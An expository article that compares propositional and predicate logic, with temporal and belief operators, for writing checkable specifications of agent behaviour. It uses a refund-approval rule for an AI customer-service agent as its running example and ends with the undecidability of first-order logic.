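# Propositional versus predicate logic for specifying agent behaviour

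## Specifying an agent in logic

Designers use propositional logic and predicate logic, the two basic languages of mathematical logic, to write down what a computer agent must, may or must not do, precisely enough for a machine to check. Propositional logic joins whole statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if-then". Predicate logic (many authors call it first-order logic) adds objects, their properties and relations, and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists". An algorithm can always determine whether propositional formulas are consistent, or whether one follows from others. No algorithm can do this for all of predicate logic, but predicate logic can express rules that propositional logic can't. Anyone who wants guarantees about an agent has to weigh the need to express such rules against the loss of an algorithm that always gives an answer.

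Wooldridge's *Intelligent Agents* defines an agent as a computer system that can act autonomously in its environment to meet its design objectives. This definition covers both a thermostat and a language model that runs a shop's customer service by calling tools to look up orders and pay out refunds. Suppose the shop gives the customer-service agent one rule: it may refund an order only if a manager has approved a refund of that same order.

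### Specification and program

A specification is a formula that states what an agent must, may or must not do. The program is whatever produces the agent's behaviour, such as code, a prompt or the weights of a neural network. The refund rule mentions none of these, and many programs satisfy it, including one that never refunds anything. A shop that also wants to give refunds needs another formula that requires them.

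*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds language-model agents to company manuals. Its travel-booking agent must check the distance before it books, and must not book flights under 500 km. An agent that checks the distance and then stops obeys both rules, so *MENTOR* adds a formula that requires a successful booking before the run ends.

A programmer can often specify an ordinary procedure with a pre-condition (what must hold at the start) and a post-condition (what will hold at the end). Wooldridge points out that this works for a program like a compiler, which takes an input and returns an output, but that it assumes the environment doesn't change while the program runs. In a shop, customers change their minds and managers approve things halfway through a conversation, so a specification for the refund agent has to cover the whole run.

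A specification can also be the program itself. In Concurrent MetateM, a language by Michael Fisher that Wooldridge describes, the programmer writes only rules in temporal logic. The system matches them against a recorded history and then tries to make the future parts of the matching rules come true. In *Formal Methods in DAI* (distributed artificial intelligence), Singh, Rao and Georgeff distinguish logic used inside the agent from logic used by a designer to reason about the agent from outside. The refund rule is for the designer's use, so the agent need not do any logic itself.

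### Propositional logic

Propositional logic starts from atomic propositions, which are either true or false and have no inner structure. Two will do here: *refund* ("the agent issues a refund") and *approved* ("a manager approves a refund"). Every atomic proposition is a formula. If p and q are formulas, then so are ¬p (not p), p ∧ q (p and q), p ∨ q (p or q) and p → q (if p then q). A situation, in this logic, is just a choice of which atomic propositions are true, and the truth of every longer formula follows from the truth of its parts:

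| refund | approved | ¬refund | refund ∧ approved | refund → approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | true |
| true | false | false | false | false |
| false | true | true | false | true |
| false | false | true | false | true |

The formula in the last column expresses a rule. It is false only when the agent issues a refund and no manager approves one. If the agent issues no refund, the formula is true whatever the manager did. Singh, Rao and Georgeff warn that this differs from "implies" in ordinary speech, since p → q can be true when p and q are unrelated. The convention is right for rules of conduct, because an agent that issues no refund has not broken any rule about refunds.

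### Predicate logic

The proposition *refund* has no part that refers to an order. A designer could introduce separate propositions *refund_A* and *refund_B* for orders A and B, but propositional logic treats these as no more alike than *refund* and *raining*, and no propositional formula generalises over them.

Predicate logic has a symbol for the order. It starts with a domain, the set of objects under discussion, such as all the orders in the shop's database. Constants such as A and B name particular objects. A predicate such as *refund(o)* expresses a property of an object, and a two-place predicate such as *approved_by(m, o)* expresses a relation between two objects. These formulas can be combined with the same connectives as in propositional logic. Predicate logic also has two quantifiers. The formula ∀o φ ("for all o, φ") is true if φ holds for every object in the domain when o stands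 for that object, and ∃o φ ("there exists an o such that φ") is true if φ holds for at least one. Without a quantifier, *refund(o)* has no truth value, because o doesn't refer to a particular order.

If the domain holds people as well as orders, the rule about managers comes out, leaving time aside, as

∀o (refund(o) → ∃m (manager(m) ∧ approved_by(m, o)))

or in English: for every order that gets a refund, there is a manager who approved it. The shorter ∀o (refund(o) → approved(o)) leaves the manager implicit, and is enough for most purposes.

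Describing a situation now requires a domain and, for each predicate, the objects or pairs of objects of which it is true. The choice of domain can change whether a formula is true. Suppose a manager approves a refund of order A and the agent refunds order B. Over the domain {A, B}, the shorter formula is false because B was refunded without approval. Over a domain that contains only A, it is true. The rule is therefore weaker if o ranges over one customer's orders than if it ranges over all the shop's orders.

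### Traces and temporal operators

None of these formulas can express order in time, so they can't require the manager's approval to come before the refund. To express that, a designer needs traces. A trace is the sequence of states or actions in one run of an agent. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) records a trace as a list of tool calls, each with its inputs, its output and some information about the state of the tools. For propositional logic, each step reduces to the set of atomic propositions true at that step. For predicate logic, each step is a full situation, and in the simplest case all the steps share one domain.

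Temporal operators place a statement in a trace. The philosopher Arthur Prior introduced the first modern ones in the 1950s, and in 1977 Amir Pnueli proposed the version that computer scientists mostly use, linear temporal logic or LTL. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* (1999), LTL treats time as a sequence of successive states of a computer's run. It is propositional logic with temporal operators added. Three operators matter most here (G, F and O in the usual notation):

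- "always φ" is true at a step if φ is true at that step and at every later one;
- "eventually φ" is true at a step if φ is true at that step or at some later one;
- "once φ" is true at a step if φ is true at that step or at some earlier one.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the trace's first step.

Authors differ on whether the present counts. Prior's operators and the past operator of Singh, Rao and Georgeff exclude it, while Anand and colleagues include it, as above. The two readings would differ if the shop had a single tool that recorded an approval and paid the refund in one step. At that step, "once approved" would be true and "approved at some earlier step" would be false. The readings agree when approvals and refunds are separate actions, one to a step.

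Standard LTL also assumes that a run never ends, and it has no past operators. Anand and colleagues use finite traces because their agents finish, and they add the past operator "once" because it lets them write prerequisites directly. Adding "once" doesn't let LTL express anything new. For example, "always, if there is a refund, there was once an approval" is true of the same traces as "no refund until an approval, and no refund at all if no approval ever comes".

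### The refund rule in both logics

In propositional logic with temporal operators, the rule becomes

always (refund → once approved)

and in predicate logic with the same operators

always, for all o, (refund(o) → once approved(o)).

Now take a run with two steps.

| Step | What happens | Propositional record | Predicate record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manager approves a refund of order A | approved | approved(A) |
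| 2 | The agent refunds order B | refund | refund(B) |

The propositional formula is true of this trace. The implication holds at step 1 because there is no refund, and at step 2 because "once approved" is true from step 1. The predicate formula is false of the trace because at step 2, with B in place of o, *refund(B)* is true but *approved(B)* is true at neither step. The shop has paid out on an order that no manager approved, and a checker that uses the propositional formula reports no violation. The checker evaluates the formula correctly, but translating "a manager approves a refund of order A" as *approved* removed the information about which order was approved.

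Anand and colleagues track each route separately, so that a distance check for Toronto–Chicago can't permit a booking for Toronto–Montreal. A rule that ignored the route could also be too strict, because one result under 500 km would forbid flights everywhere. Anand and colleagues found a related fault in SOP-Bench, a benchmark for agents that follow written procedures. Its scorer checked the outputs of tool calls but ignored the arguments, and in the patient-intake tasks the mock registration tool returned the correct output whatever arguments the agent gave it. Among the runs scored as successes, 68% of Qwen3's and 48% of Llama 3.1's contained a registration that didn't match the agent's own earlier lookups.

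Kamath and colleagues, whose test cases include a retail customer-service agent, designed a small language in which a developer can write the link between two calls explicitly. One of their examples is

Before(read(file = f1), True, open(file = f2), f1 == f2)

which means that the agent may read a file only if it has opened that same file earlier. They translate such rules into predicate logic with quantifiers over times in place of temporal operators: for every time t at which the agent reads a file f1, there is an earlier time t′ at which it opened a file f2, and f1 = f2. Put "refund" for "read", "approve" for "open" and orders for files, and this is the refund rule. Delete the equation f1 = f2, and what remains is the propositional version.

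Even the predicate formula may not be what the shop wants. After one approval of order A, the agent can refund A ten times without violating the formula. Wooldridge gives a Concurrent MetateM rule for a similar case, where an agent that hands out a shared resource may give it only if someone has asked since the agent last gave it. The shop could likewise require an approval of the order since its last refund. Neither formula covers the size of the refund, either.

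### Satisfiable, valid, entails

Most questions a designer asks about a specification are about satisfiability, validity or entailment. A formula is satisfiable if it is true in at least one situation, and valid if it is true in every situation. A set of formulas entails a formula ψ if ψ is true in every situation where the whole set is true. A "situation" is a row of the truth table in propositional logic, a domain with its predicates in predicate logic, and a whole trace when the logic has temporal operators.

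A useful rule is satisfiable but not valid. An unsatisfiable rule, such as *refund ∧ ¬refund*, leaves the agent no way to comply, and a valid rule, such as *refund ∨ ¬refund*, forbids nothing.

It is easy to write inconsistent requirements by accident. Suppose the shop keeps the refund rule and adds "eventually refund(A)", because the customer has a right to the money, and "always ¬approved(A)", because managers may not approve orders from that supplier. Any two of these requirements are satisfiable together, but all three are not, so the agent will break at least one whatever it does.

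A designer can compare two specifications by checking whether one entails the other. Here *refund* means "some order gets a refund" and *approved* means "a manager approves a refund of some order". The predicate rule then entails the propositional rule, because if each refund has its own earlier approval, some approval precedes any refund. The converse fails, as the trace with orders A and B shows. The propositional rule is therefore weaker, and proving that an agent satisfies it does not prove that each refund has its own earlier approval.

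A formula is valid exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable, and φ entails ψ exactly when φ ∧ ¬ψ is unsatisfiable, so a program that tests satisfiability can also test validity and entailment. Kamath and colleagues use such a program while the agent runs. Before each tool call, it tests whether the trace so far, with the new call added, can still be continued in a way that satisfies the specification. If not, the call doesn't go ahead.

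### The right rule and a rule that a machine can check

A designer wants two things from a specification: that it state the right rule, and that someone can check the agent against it.

No satisfiability test can establish that the rule is right, because the rule must be compared with a sentence in a manual or an intention in someone's head. Anand and colleagues have one language model translate a manual into formulas while another writes example runs and labels them compliant or not, and they revise until the formulas and labels agree. They regard agreement as some evidence, but not proof, that the translation is faithful. The choice of logic does determine whether the right rule can be written down at all, and rules about orders, customers and files often require predicate logic.

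Wanting to check a specification is a reason to prefer a less expressive logic. Singh, Rao and Georgeff want a formalism that is expressive enough for the practical problem but still tractable, and they call finding one "a nontrivial challenge". Ideally, they write, one language would serve both the agent and its designer. They doubt this is feasible in general, because an agent in a changing environment needs answers quickly, while a designer needs to describe complicated behaviour.

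The same conflict arose in runtime monitoring, which means testing a trace against a formula while the agent runs. Havelund and co-authors recall that very early monitoring systems handled only the names of events, for which propositional temporal logic was enough. In practice events also carry data, such as an order number, which complicates both the specification languages and the algorithms. *Runtime Verification*, a paper in NASA's archive that gives monitoring algorithms for both logics, describes the first-order case as "drastically more challenging".

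How much harder predicate logic is to work with depends on the question. Anyone can check the two-step trace against the predicate rule by hand, but the consistency of an arbitrary set of predicate formulas is undecidable, which means that no single algorithm always halts with the right yes or no.

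## What quantifiers let a specification say

A designer who moves from propositional to predicate logic can distinguish more situations, but loses an algorithm that always gives an answer. A language expresses a property of situations if one of its formulas is true in exactly the situations that have the property. One language is more expressive than another if it expresses every property the other does and at least one more. The quickest way to prove that a language can't express a property is to find one situation that has the property and one that doesn't, such that no formula of the language is true in one and false in the other.

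In two runs, a manager approves a refund of order A, but the agent refunds A in one run and order B in the other. If the only atomic propositions are *approved* and *refund*, both runs have the same record, so no propositional formula can tell them apart, whatever temporal operators it contains.

Succinctness concerns only the length of formulas. Suppose the shop has just the orders A and B, and the designer adds a separate pair of propositions for each. Then

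always (refund_A → once approved_A) ∧ always (refund_B → once approved_B)

is true of exactly the runs that satisfy the predicate rule. A thousand orders require a thousand such conjuncts. If the rule also covers who approved what, and the shop has fifty managers, the designer needs 50,000 propositions for the approvals alone. The formula becomes unwieldy, but it still expresses the rule. Over a fixed finite domain, then, quantifiers shorten specifications without adding expressiveness.

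### Rules with no limit on the number of objects

If a shop doesn't know in advance how many orders it will take, no propositional formula can express the refund rule, even if the designer provides propositions for every possible order (*refund_1*, *approved_1*, *refund_2*, *approved_2* and so on). Every formula is finite, so there is always some order k whose propositions it doesn't contain. Suppose that in one run a manager approves a refund of k at the first step and the agent pays it at the second. In another run, nothing happens at the first step and the agent pays the refund at the second. The runs differ only in *approved_k*, which the formula doesn't contain, so the formula is either true of both runs or false of both. The refund rule, however, is true of the first run and false of the second.

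Belardinelli and Lomuscio (2014), in *Interactions between Knowledge and Time in a First-Order Logic for Multi-Agent Systems*, make the same point about specifications for several agents. One of their formulas expresses that every resource will eventually be requested by somebody and will stay available to everybody until then, and that this is common knowledge, meaning that all the agents know it, all know that all know it, and so on. They stress that such formulas have no propositional equivalent if the domain is infinite, or if nobody can bound its size in advance. The second condition applies to shops, because every real shop has finitely many orders but the designer wants one formula that works however many there are.

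Generating a new propositional formula whenever an order arrives works for the refund rule, because the infinite list with one formula per order is true of exactly the runs that follow the rule. It doesn't work for a rule that every complaint must get some answer, if there is no limit on the number of messages that might be the answer.

No list of propositional formulas, even an infinite one, can express that at least one of infinitely many possible messages answers a complaint c. Let *answers_1*, *answers_2* and so on stand for "message 1 answers c", "message 2 answers c" and so on. Suppose some list were jointly true in exactly the situations where at least one message answers c. Adding ¬*answers_1*, ¬*answers_2* and so on for every message would make the list unsatisfiable. By the compactness theorem for propositional logic, some finite part of the extended list would then also be unsatisfiable.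 But a finite part rules out only finitely many messages, so a situation where only some other message answers c satisfies it, which is a contradiction. In predicate logic, the single formula ∃m answers(m, c) expresses the condition.

Because customers will place new orders, the designer also has to decide whether the domain may grow during a run. Belardinelli and Lomuscio use one unchanging domain for the whole system, so swapping "for all" with "at the next step" or with "the agent knows that" doesn't affect a formula's truth. With a growing domain, such a swap can change what a formula covers. Evaluated on Monday morning, "for every order, always: no refund without approval" covers only the orders that exist then. The refund rule needs the form "always, for every order: no refund without approval", which also covers an order placed on Tuesday.

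A designer who prefers the unchanging domain can include in it every order that will ever exist and add a predicate *placed(o)* that is true of the orders customers have placed so far. Whoever writes the specification must then remember to use this predicate. Without it, "There is an order that the agent has not refunded" would be true on the shop's first day, before it had any customers.

### The quantifiers inside LTL

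LTL has no quantifiers in its notation, but its temporal operators are quantifiers over times. If we treat each proposition as a one-place predicate of steps, so that *approved(s)* means "a manager approves a refund at step s", the operators translate into quantifiers over those steps. Belardinelli and Lomuscio read "p until q" as "eventually q, and until then p".

| Temporal formula, at step t | First-order translation |
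|---|---|
| always p | ∀s (s ≥ t → p(s)) |
| eventually p | ∃s (s ≥ t ∧ p(s)) |
| once p | ∃s (s ≤ t ∧ p(s)) |
| p until q | ∃s (s ≥ t ∧ q(s) ∧ ∀r (t ≤ r ∧ r < s → p(r))) |

The propositional refund rule becomes ∀t (refund(t) → ∃s (s ≤ t ∧ approved(s))).

The translation in this direction is easy and proceeds one operator at a time. In 1968 the logician Hans Kamp proved the surprising converse. Over linear time, a first-order formula about a single moment has an equivalent built from the propositional connectives, "until" and "since" (the past counterpart of "until"), provided the formula uses only one-place predicates of times, "earlier than" and quantifiers over times, nested to any depth. (Kamp's versions of both operators exclude the present, so they can also express "at the next step".) Later work showed that the future operators are enough for runs that have a first step and formulas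 evaluated at that step. LTL is therefore exactly as expressive as first-order logic with "earlier than" and one-place predicates of times.

The theorem also implies that first-order logic over "earlier than" can't express anything that LTL can't. For example, a shop might want an audit at every second step, with no rule about the steps in between. LTL can easily express strict alternation between audit and no audit, but it can't express this rule, so switching to quantifiers over times would not help.

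In the predicate refund rule, *approved(o, s)* is a two-place predicate relating an order to a time, so Kamp's theorem doesn't cover it. Propositional temporal logic has quantifiers over times but, unlike the predicate version, lacks quantifiers over objects. A logic with both kinds is undecidable, because its formulas can describe the computation of an arbitrary program step by step.

### How much shorter a first-order formula can be

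Equal expressiveness is compatible with enormous differences in length, even when the formulas are only about times. Suppose the shop wants consistent decisions: any two refund requests that are alike in n yes-or-no features (first order or not, damaged or not, and so on) must get the same decision. Let each step of a log be one request. Writing p ↔ q for "p and q are both true or both false", the first-order formula is

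∀s ∀t ((f1(s) ↔ f1(t)) ∧ … ∧ (fn(s) ↔ fn(t)) → (paid(s) ↔ paid(t)))

and its length grows in proportion to n. In LTL there is no variable to carry the features of one request over to another. The obvious LTL formula goes through every combination of features and requires that the agent always pays requests of that kind or never does. With n features there are 2ⁿ combinations, and for 20 features that means 1,048,576 clauses.

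Kousha Etessami, Moshe Vardi and Thomas Wilke used a property of this form to show that no equivalent LTL formula avoids the growth. Their argument uses complete logs, which contain each combination of features once, in a fixed order. A complete log amounts to a policy, with a yes or no for each combination, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) of them. One complete log followed by another obeys the rule exactly when the two are identical.

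Standard constructions turn an LTL formula of length m into a nondeterministic finite automaton that reads a log step by step and whose number of states is at most exponential in m. If the automaton accepts two different doubled logs and is in the same state halfway through both, it also accepts the first half of one followed by the second half of the other, which breaks the rule. So it needs at least 2^(2ⁿ) states, one for each policy, and m must grow at least in proportion to 2ⁿ.

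That example needs only two variables. With more variables and deeper nesting of quantifiers, the gap outgrows any fixed stack of exponentials. Larry Stockmeyer's work in the 1970s showed that short first-order formulas can be satisfiable only by traces whose length is a tower 2^(2^(2^…)), with a height that increases with the formula. Every satisfiable LTL formula of length m is satisfied by a finite trace of length at most exponential in m. An LTL equivalent of such a first-order formula must therefore be at least roughly as long as the logarithm of the tower, which is a tower with one level fewer. Losing one level makes little difference once the towers are tall, since a tower of five twos is already 2^65,536.

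These are worst cases, and the refund rule is about as short in either notation when it doesn't distinguish between orders. The results are still a reason not to judge a specification by its length. The consistency rule takes one line, but an automaton that checks it must keep track of a million combinations.

### Believing that someone approved

Some specifications concern what an agent believes or wants, as well as what it does. The usual semantics treats belief as another hidden quantifier. An agent believes φ if φ is true in every possible world compatible with its beliefs. *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015) sets out this semantics in detail. "BDI" stands for belief, desire and intention, and most logics of this kind are based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of practical reasoning.

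Once a language has both a belief operator Bel and quantifiers over objects, their order matters. Suppose the refund agent sees that order A has the status "approved", and that only Ines or Omar could have set it. In some of the worlds compatible with its beliefs Ines approved the refund, and in the others Omar did. Then

Bel ∃m approved_by(m, A)

is true, because every one of these worlds contains somebody who approved. But

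∃m Bel approved_by(m, A)

is false, because no one person is the approver in all of them. The agent believes that someone approved, and there is no one whom it believes to have approved. Philosophers call a belief of the form Bel ∃m *de dicto* (about what is said) and one of the form ∃m Bel *de re* (about the thing). If the shop's rule is only that the agent must believe the refund has approval, the *de dicto* form will do. If the agent has to enter the approver's name on the refund slip, the rule must be *de re*.

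The AI researcher Robert Moore put this distinction at the centre of a theory of action. As Belardinelli and Lomuscio describe it, the theory deals with what an agent must know before it acts and how its actions change what it knows. An agent can telephone Mary only if there is some number that it knows to be hers. Knowing that she has a number isn't enough. Looking her up in a directory takes the agent from *de dicto* knowledge that she has a number to *de re* knowledge of which number it is, and only then can it dial. A specification that permits dialling whenever the agent knows that Mary has a number permits an action that the agent can't carry out.

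With two managers, propositional logic can express the distinction too. "Bel (Ines approved ∨ Omar approved)" and "Bel (Ines approved) ∨ Bel (Omar approved)" are different formulas, and only the first is true in the example. The designer needs a quantifier when there is no fixed list of candidates, as is normal for telephone numbers.

Quantifying into belief also raises the question of whether an agent that knows something about an object under one name must know it under another. Suppose the warehouse calls an order W17 and the website calls the same order 8842. The agent has read the approval of W17 but doesn't know that 8842 is the same order. In Belardinelli and Lomuscio's semantics, a constant stands for the same object at every point of every run. If W17 and 8842 are both constants for one order, anything the agent knows about W17 it also knows about 8842, so the specification can't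 describe the agent's confusion or the double refund that may result. The designer can avoid this by treating order numbers as objects in their own right, with a predicate *has_number(o, n)*. This predicate can hold of different pairs in different worlds, so the agent can be unsure which order has which number.

### Intention as Cohen and Levesque define it

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, offered principles for the balance among an agent's beliefs, goals, actions and intentions, and intended them as specifications for artificial agents as well as an approximate theory of human action. Bratman had argued that intention can't be reduced to belief and desire. Cohen and Levesque nevertheless defined it from simpler notions, in three stages. Meyer and colleagues give a slightly simplified version:

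- an agent has the achievement goal φ if it prefers that φ be eventually true and believes that φ is false now;
- it has the persistent goal φ if it has the achievement goal φ and will keep it until it believes either that φ is true or that φ will never be true;
- it intends φ if it has the persistent goal φ and believes that eventually there will be some action of its own after which φ is true.

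The first two stages are propositional, except that their operators implicitly quantify over times and worlds. Defining intention requires an explicit quantifier, "some action". Without it, a refund agent that merely expects a colleague to pay the customer would count as intending the payment.

The quantifier stands inside the belief, so the agent need only believe that some action of its own will lead to φ, without having a particular one in mind. This fits Bratman's view that intentions start out as rough plans. Meyer and colleagues give the example of someone who intends in autumn to visit Paris in the spring, but chooses the train over the plane only months later. If "there is an action" came before "believes", this person would not have the intention until they had settled the details.

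A designer can replace "some action" with a long disjunction if the agent chooses from a fixed list of single actions. But a plan is usually a sequence of actions, and no finite list contains every sequence. Sadek and Bretier considered a stronger definition that uses "every" instead of "some", so that the agent prefers to perform every action it believes would lead to its goal. Critics objected that this commits the agent to illegal and ruinously expensive means. Meyer and colleagues note that it might oblige the traveller to steal a car during a train strike.

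### Rao and Georgeff from 1991 to 1998

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, stayed closer to Bratman and treated intention as a basic notion alongside belief and goal. They started from CTL*, a propositional logic of branching time, in which an agent faces several possible futures at each moment. They added operators for belief, goal and intention, and quantifiers over individuals and events. CTL* already had a complete axiomatisation, which is a set of axioms and rules that can prove every valid formula. Rao and Georgeff set completeness aside for their extension because their main aim was an expressive semantics for intention. Every first-order formula is also a formula of their logic, so satisfiability is undecidable.

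They use little of this expressiveness. None of the eight axioms of their basic system contains a quantifier over objects or events. One axiom requires an agent to perform any primitive action it intends to do now, and another forbids it to keep an intention for ever. Their theorem about a "blindly committed" agent contains no such quantifier either. Such an agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded, and since it can't keep the intention for ever, it must eventually believe it has succeeded.

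A quantifier appears in a theorem about "single-minded" agents, which also drop an intention once they stop believing that it is achievable. An earlier version of the theorem assumed that the agent keeps believing the intention is achievable, which dissatisfied Rao and Georgeff because an agent can't control whether it does. In the improved version, there is at every moment some primitive action that the agent intends to do and over which it preserves its beliefs about the goal. For an agent with a finite set of actions, such as looking up an order, paying a refund and passing the case to a human, this condition could be written with "or" instead of a quantifier. The commitment results therefore hardly depend on the logic being first-order.

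Rao and Georgeff reported in *BDI Agents* (1995) that many system builders saw little practical relevance in logics that had no complete axiomatisation and that machines couldn't handle efficiently. They replied, in part, that a theorem prover might help a designer off-line but couldn't run the agent, because it could take an unbounded time to answer.

The practical system that Rao and Georgeff described therefore stores only ground literals as beliefs about the current state of the world. A ground literal is a statement such as *approved_by(Ines, A)*, or the negation of one, with no variables, "or" or "if-then". The system can store the belief that Ines approved A, but if the agent has learned only that somebody did, no ground literal using *approved_by* can record it. Rao and Georgeff accepted this loss of expressive power, and a system in this style, OASIS, was on trial managing air traffic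 at Sydney airport with up to seventy or eighty agents running at once.

Rao (1995) studied propositional logics of linear time in *Decision Procedures for Propositional Linear-Time Belief-Desire-Intention Logics*. In *Decision procedures for BDI logics*, Rao and Georgeff (1998) gave complete axiomatisations for a family of branching-time logics and presented algorithms that test whether a formula is satisfiable or valid. They found that these algorithms have no greater computational complexity than the underlying temporal logic requires.

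With propositional logic, a designer can have a machine check whether a set of requirements on an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions is consistent, and be sure of getting an answer. But the designer can no longer quantify over individuals and events. The designer can still require that an agent which intends to pay a refund believes that the refund has approval, but can't require this for each of an unlimited number of orders, or require that there be someone whom the agent believes to have approved the refund. The move to propositional logic was thorough enough to affect descriptions of the earlier work. *Decision Procedure for Temporal Logic of Belief and Actions* (Pliuškevičius and Pliuškevičienė, 2004) cites the 1991 paper for BDI logics and describes these as combinations of propositional logics, although the 1991 logic was not propositional.

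La Torre and Parlato (2020) found in *On the Model-Checking of Branching-time Temporal Logic with BDI Modalities* that adding the mental operators without quantifiers does not change the complexity class of model checking. This suggests that the quantifiers cause most of the difficulty in the 1991 logic, but propositional logics can be difficult too. Belardinelli and Lomuscio recall that even the propositional logic has no complete axiomatisation for groups of two or more agents with common knowledge and perfect recall, where each agent's state records everything that has happened to it. The difficulty there comes from the way knowledge and time interact.

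### Wooldridge's LORA

Wooldridge's LORA, the Logic of Rational Agents, lets designers use quantifiers in their specifications. It combines a BDI logic, a first-order logic with three sorts of objects, and dynamic logic, which has operators for what is true after an action. By contrast, *Formal Methods in DAI*, which Rao and Georgeff wrote with Singh, keeps predicate logic out of its specification languages and uses it only to define what their operators mean.

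Pliuškevičius and Pliuškevičienė state that LORA is neither complete nor decidable. Belardinelli and Lomuscio are more cautious, writing that some frameworks of this kind are so rich that they are unlikely to have a finite axiomatisation, let alone be decidable. LORA is certainly undecidable, since it contains ordinary predicate logic. However, Pliuškevičius and Pliuškevičienė give a decision procedure for formulas of a restricted form in what they take to be the core of LORA's propositional fragment, which covers belief, branching time and actions.

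Wooldridge's book *Reasoning about Rational Agents* (2000) uses operators for belief, desire and intention. He could instead have written everything in first-order logic, with explicit variables for worlds and times. According to a review of the book, this would meet some of the requirements, but only through "extremely tedious constructions". The operators keep such specifications to a reasonable length. According to the review, there is little hope of a full axiomatisation of LORA, the book's logic, and purists will probably object.

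## Decidability and what it costs

A class of yes-or-no questions is decidable if a single algorithm halts with the right answer on every question in the class. It is semi-decidable if a single algorithm halts with "yes" whenever the answer is yes and never gives a wrong answer, though it may run forever when the answer is no. If one algorithm confirms every yes and another confirms every no, the class is decidable, because we can run the two side by side and wait for one to halt.

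"Decidable" and "undecidable" describe classes of questions, not single questions. For any one specification, either the program that prints "consistent" or the program that prints "inconsistent" gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which. The undecidability of predicate logic means that every consistency checker fails on some specification, although another program would answer correctly for that specification.

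### Truth tables

Propositional validity is decidable because a truth table is finite. A formula with n propositions has a table with 2ⁿ rows, and an algorithm can fill them in and look for a row where the formula is false. To decide satisfiability, the algorithm looks for a row where the formula is true.

The truth table for the refund rule has four rows. Thirty orders with two propositions each require sixty propositions and about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ rows. A computer that checks a billion rows a second would finish, but only after 36 years.

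Predicate logic has no such truth table. The domain can be of any size, including infinite, so there are infinitely many situations to check. This alone doesn't prove undecidability, since an algorithm might avoid checking them one by one. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a method to determine whether any formula of predicate logic is valid. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no such method exists.

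### A program's run as a formula

The proof rests on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Suppose some algorithm H could always do this. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program p and uses H to find out whether p halts when given its own text as input. D loops forever if p halts, and halts otherwise. Given its own text, D halts exactly when it doesn't halt. This is a contradiction, so H can't exist.

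The second step translates programs into formulas. Turing did this for his own machines, which write on a tape, but a simpler kind makes the formulas shorter. In the 1960s Marvin Minsky showed that a machine with just two counters can carry out any computation, if its instructions can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it and test whether it is 0. No algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it halts when both counters start at 0. Here is a small program for one:

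1. Add 1 to the first counter and go to 2.
2. If the first counter is 0, go to 3. Otherwise subtract 1 from it and go to 2.
3. Stop.

Let *at_1(x, y)* mean that at some point the machine is about to carry out instruction 1 with x in the first counter and y in the second, and likewise for the other instructions. Let *next(x)* stand for the number after x. A two-place predicate could replace this function. Four formulas describe the program.

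| Part of the program | Formula |
|---|---|
| Start | at_1(0, 0) |
| Instruction 1 | ∀x ∀y (at_1(x, y) → at_2(next(x), y)) |
| Instruction 2, counter above 0 | ∀x ∀y (at_2(next(x), y) → at_2(x, y)) |
| Instruction 2, counter at 0 | ∀y (at_2(0, y) → at_3(0, y)) |

Call their conjunction P. The formula P → ∃x ∃y at_3(x, y) is valid exactly when the machine halts.

This machine halts. In any situation where P is true, *at_1(0, 0)* is true, and so are *at_2(next(0), 0)*, *at_2(0, 0)* and *at_3(0, 0)*, each following from the one before. The argument follows the machine's run step by step and works whatever the domain contains and whatever the predicates mean. Every halting run gives a finite chain of this kind.

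If instruction 2 instead sends the machine back to instruction 1 after subtracting, the machine runs for ever, and the third formula becomes ∀x ∀y (at_2(next(x), y) → at_1(x, y)). We can take the natural numbers as the domain and let *at_1* be true only of (0, 0), *at_2* only of (1, 0), and *at_3* of nothing. Then P is true and the conclusion is false, so the formula isn't valid. We can build such a situation for any other machine that never halts by letting each predicate hold of exactly the counter values that occur at its instruction.

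An algorithm that decides validity in predicate logic would therefore solve the halting problem. So would an algorithm for satisfiability or entailment, since either could be used to decide validity. An ordinary workflow rule, such as "after a ticket passes triage, open a ticket with the next number and send it to billing", has much the same form as the formula for instruction 1.

### Why a yes still arrives

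Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that every valid formula of predicate logic has a proof in a fixed system of axioms and rules, a result known as his completeness theorem. A proof is a finite text, and a program can check whether a given text proves a given formula. So a program can check all texts in order of length until it finds a proof. If the formula is valid, the program will eventually find one, and otherwise it will run forever. Validity in predicate logic is therefore semi-decidable. Practical theorem provers search far more efficiently, and the good ones will still eventually find a proof of any valid formula.

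If a specification entails a safety property, the prover will eventually confirm it. This guarantee is less useful for checking consistency, because the prover will eventually derive a contradiction if the shop's requirements contain one, but may never halt if they are consistent, as the designer hopes.

Giving up after a set time does not help either. If an hour passes without an answer, the requirements may be consistent, or the contradiction may take two hours to find. No computable limit on the search is long enough for every formula. If one were, a program could search up to the limit and then answer "no", which would make validity decidable.

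### Finite domains

Since real shops are finite, a designer may care only about finite domains. This can change which specifications are consistent. Suppose the shop requires that every employee have a more senior employee to sign off their refunds:

∀x ∃y senior(y, x)

Suppose also that nobody is senior to themselves, and that anyone senior to your senior is senior to you. No finite, non-empty staff can satisfy all three requirements. If you start with any employee and keep moving to someone more senior, you never meet the same person twice, so a finite staff runs out. An infinite staff could satisfy them, with employee 2 senior to employee 1, employee 3 senior to employee 2, and so on. A prover for ordinary predicate logic will therefore never find a contradiction, even though no shop can comply.

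Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that validity over finite domains is not even semi-decidable. Satisfiability over finite domains is semi-decidable, because a program can try every situation with one object, then with two, and so on, until it finds one where the formula is true. The proof for validity again uses the halting problem. A halting run is finite, so a finite table can record it, with one row for each moment and one column for each cell of the machine's memory. For every machine there is a formula that is true over a finite domain only if the domain contains such a record. Over finite domains, the formula is satisfiable exactly when the machine halts, and its negation is valid exactly when the machine runs forever.

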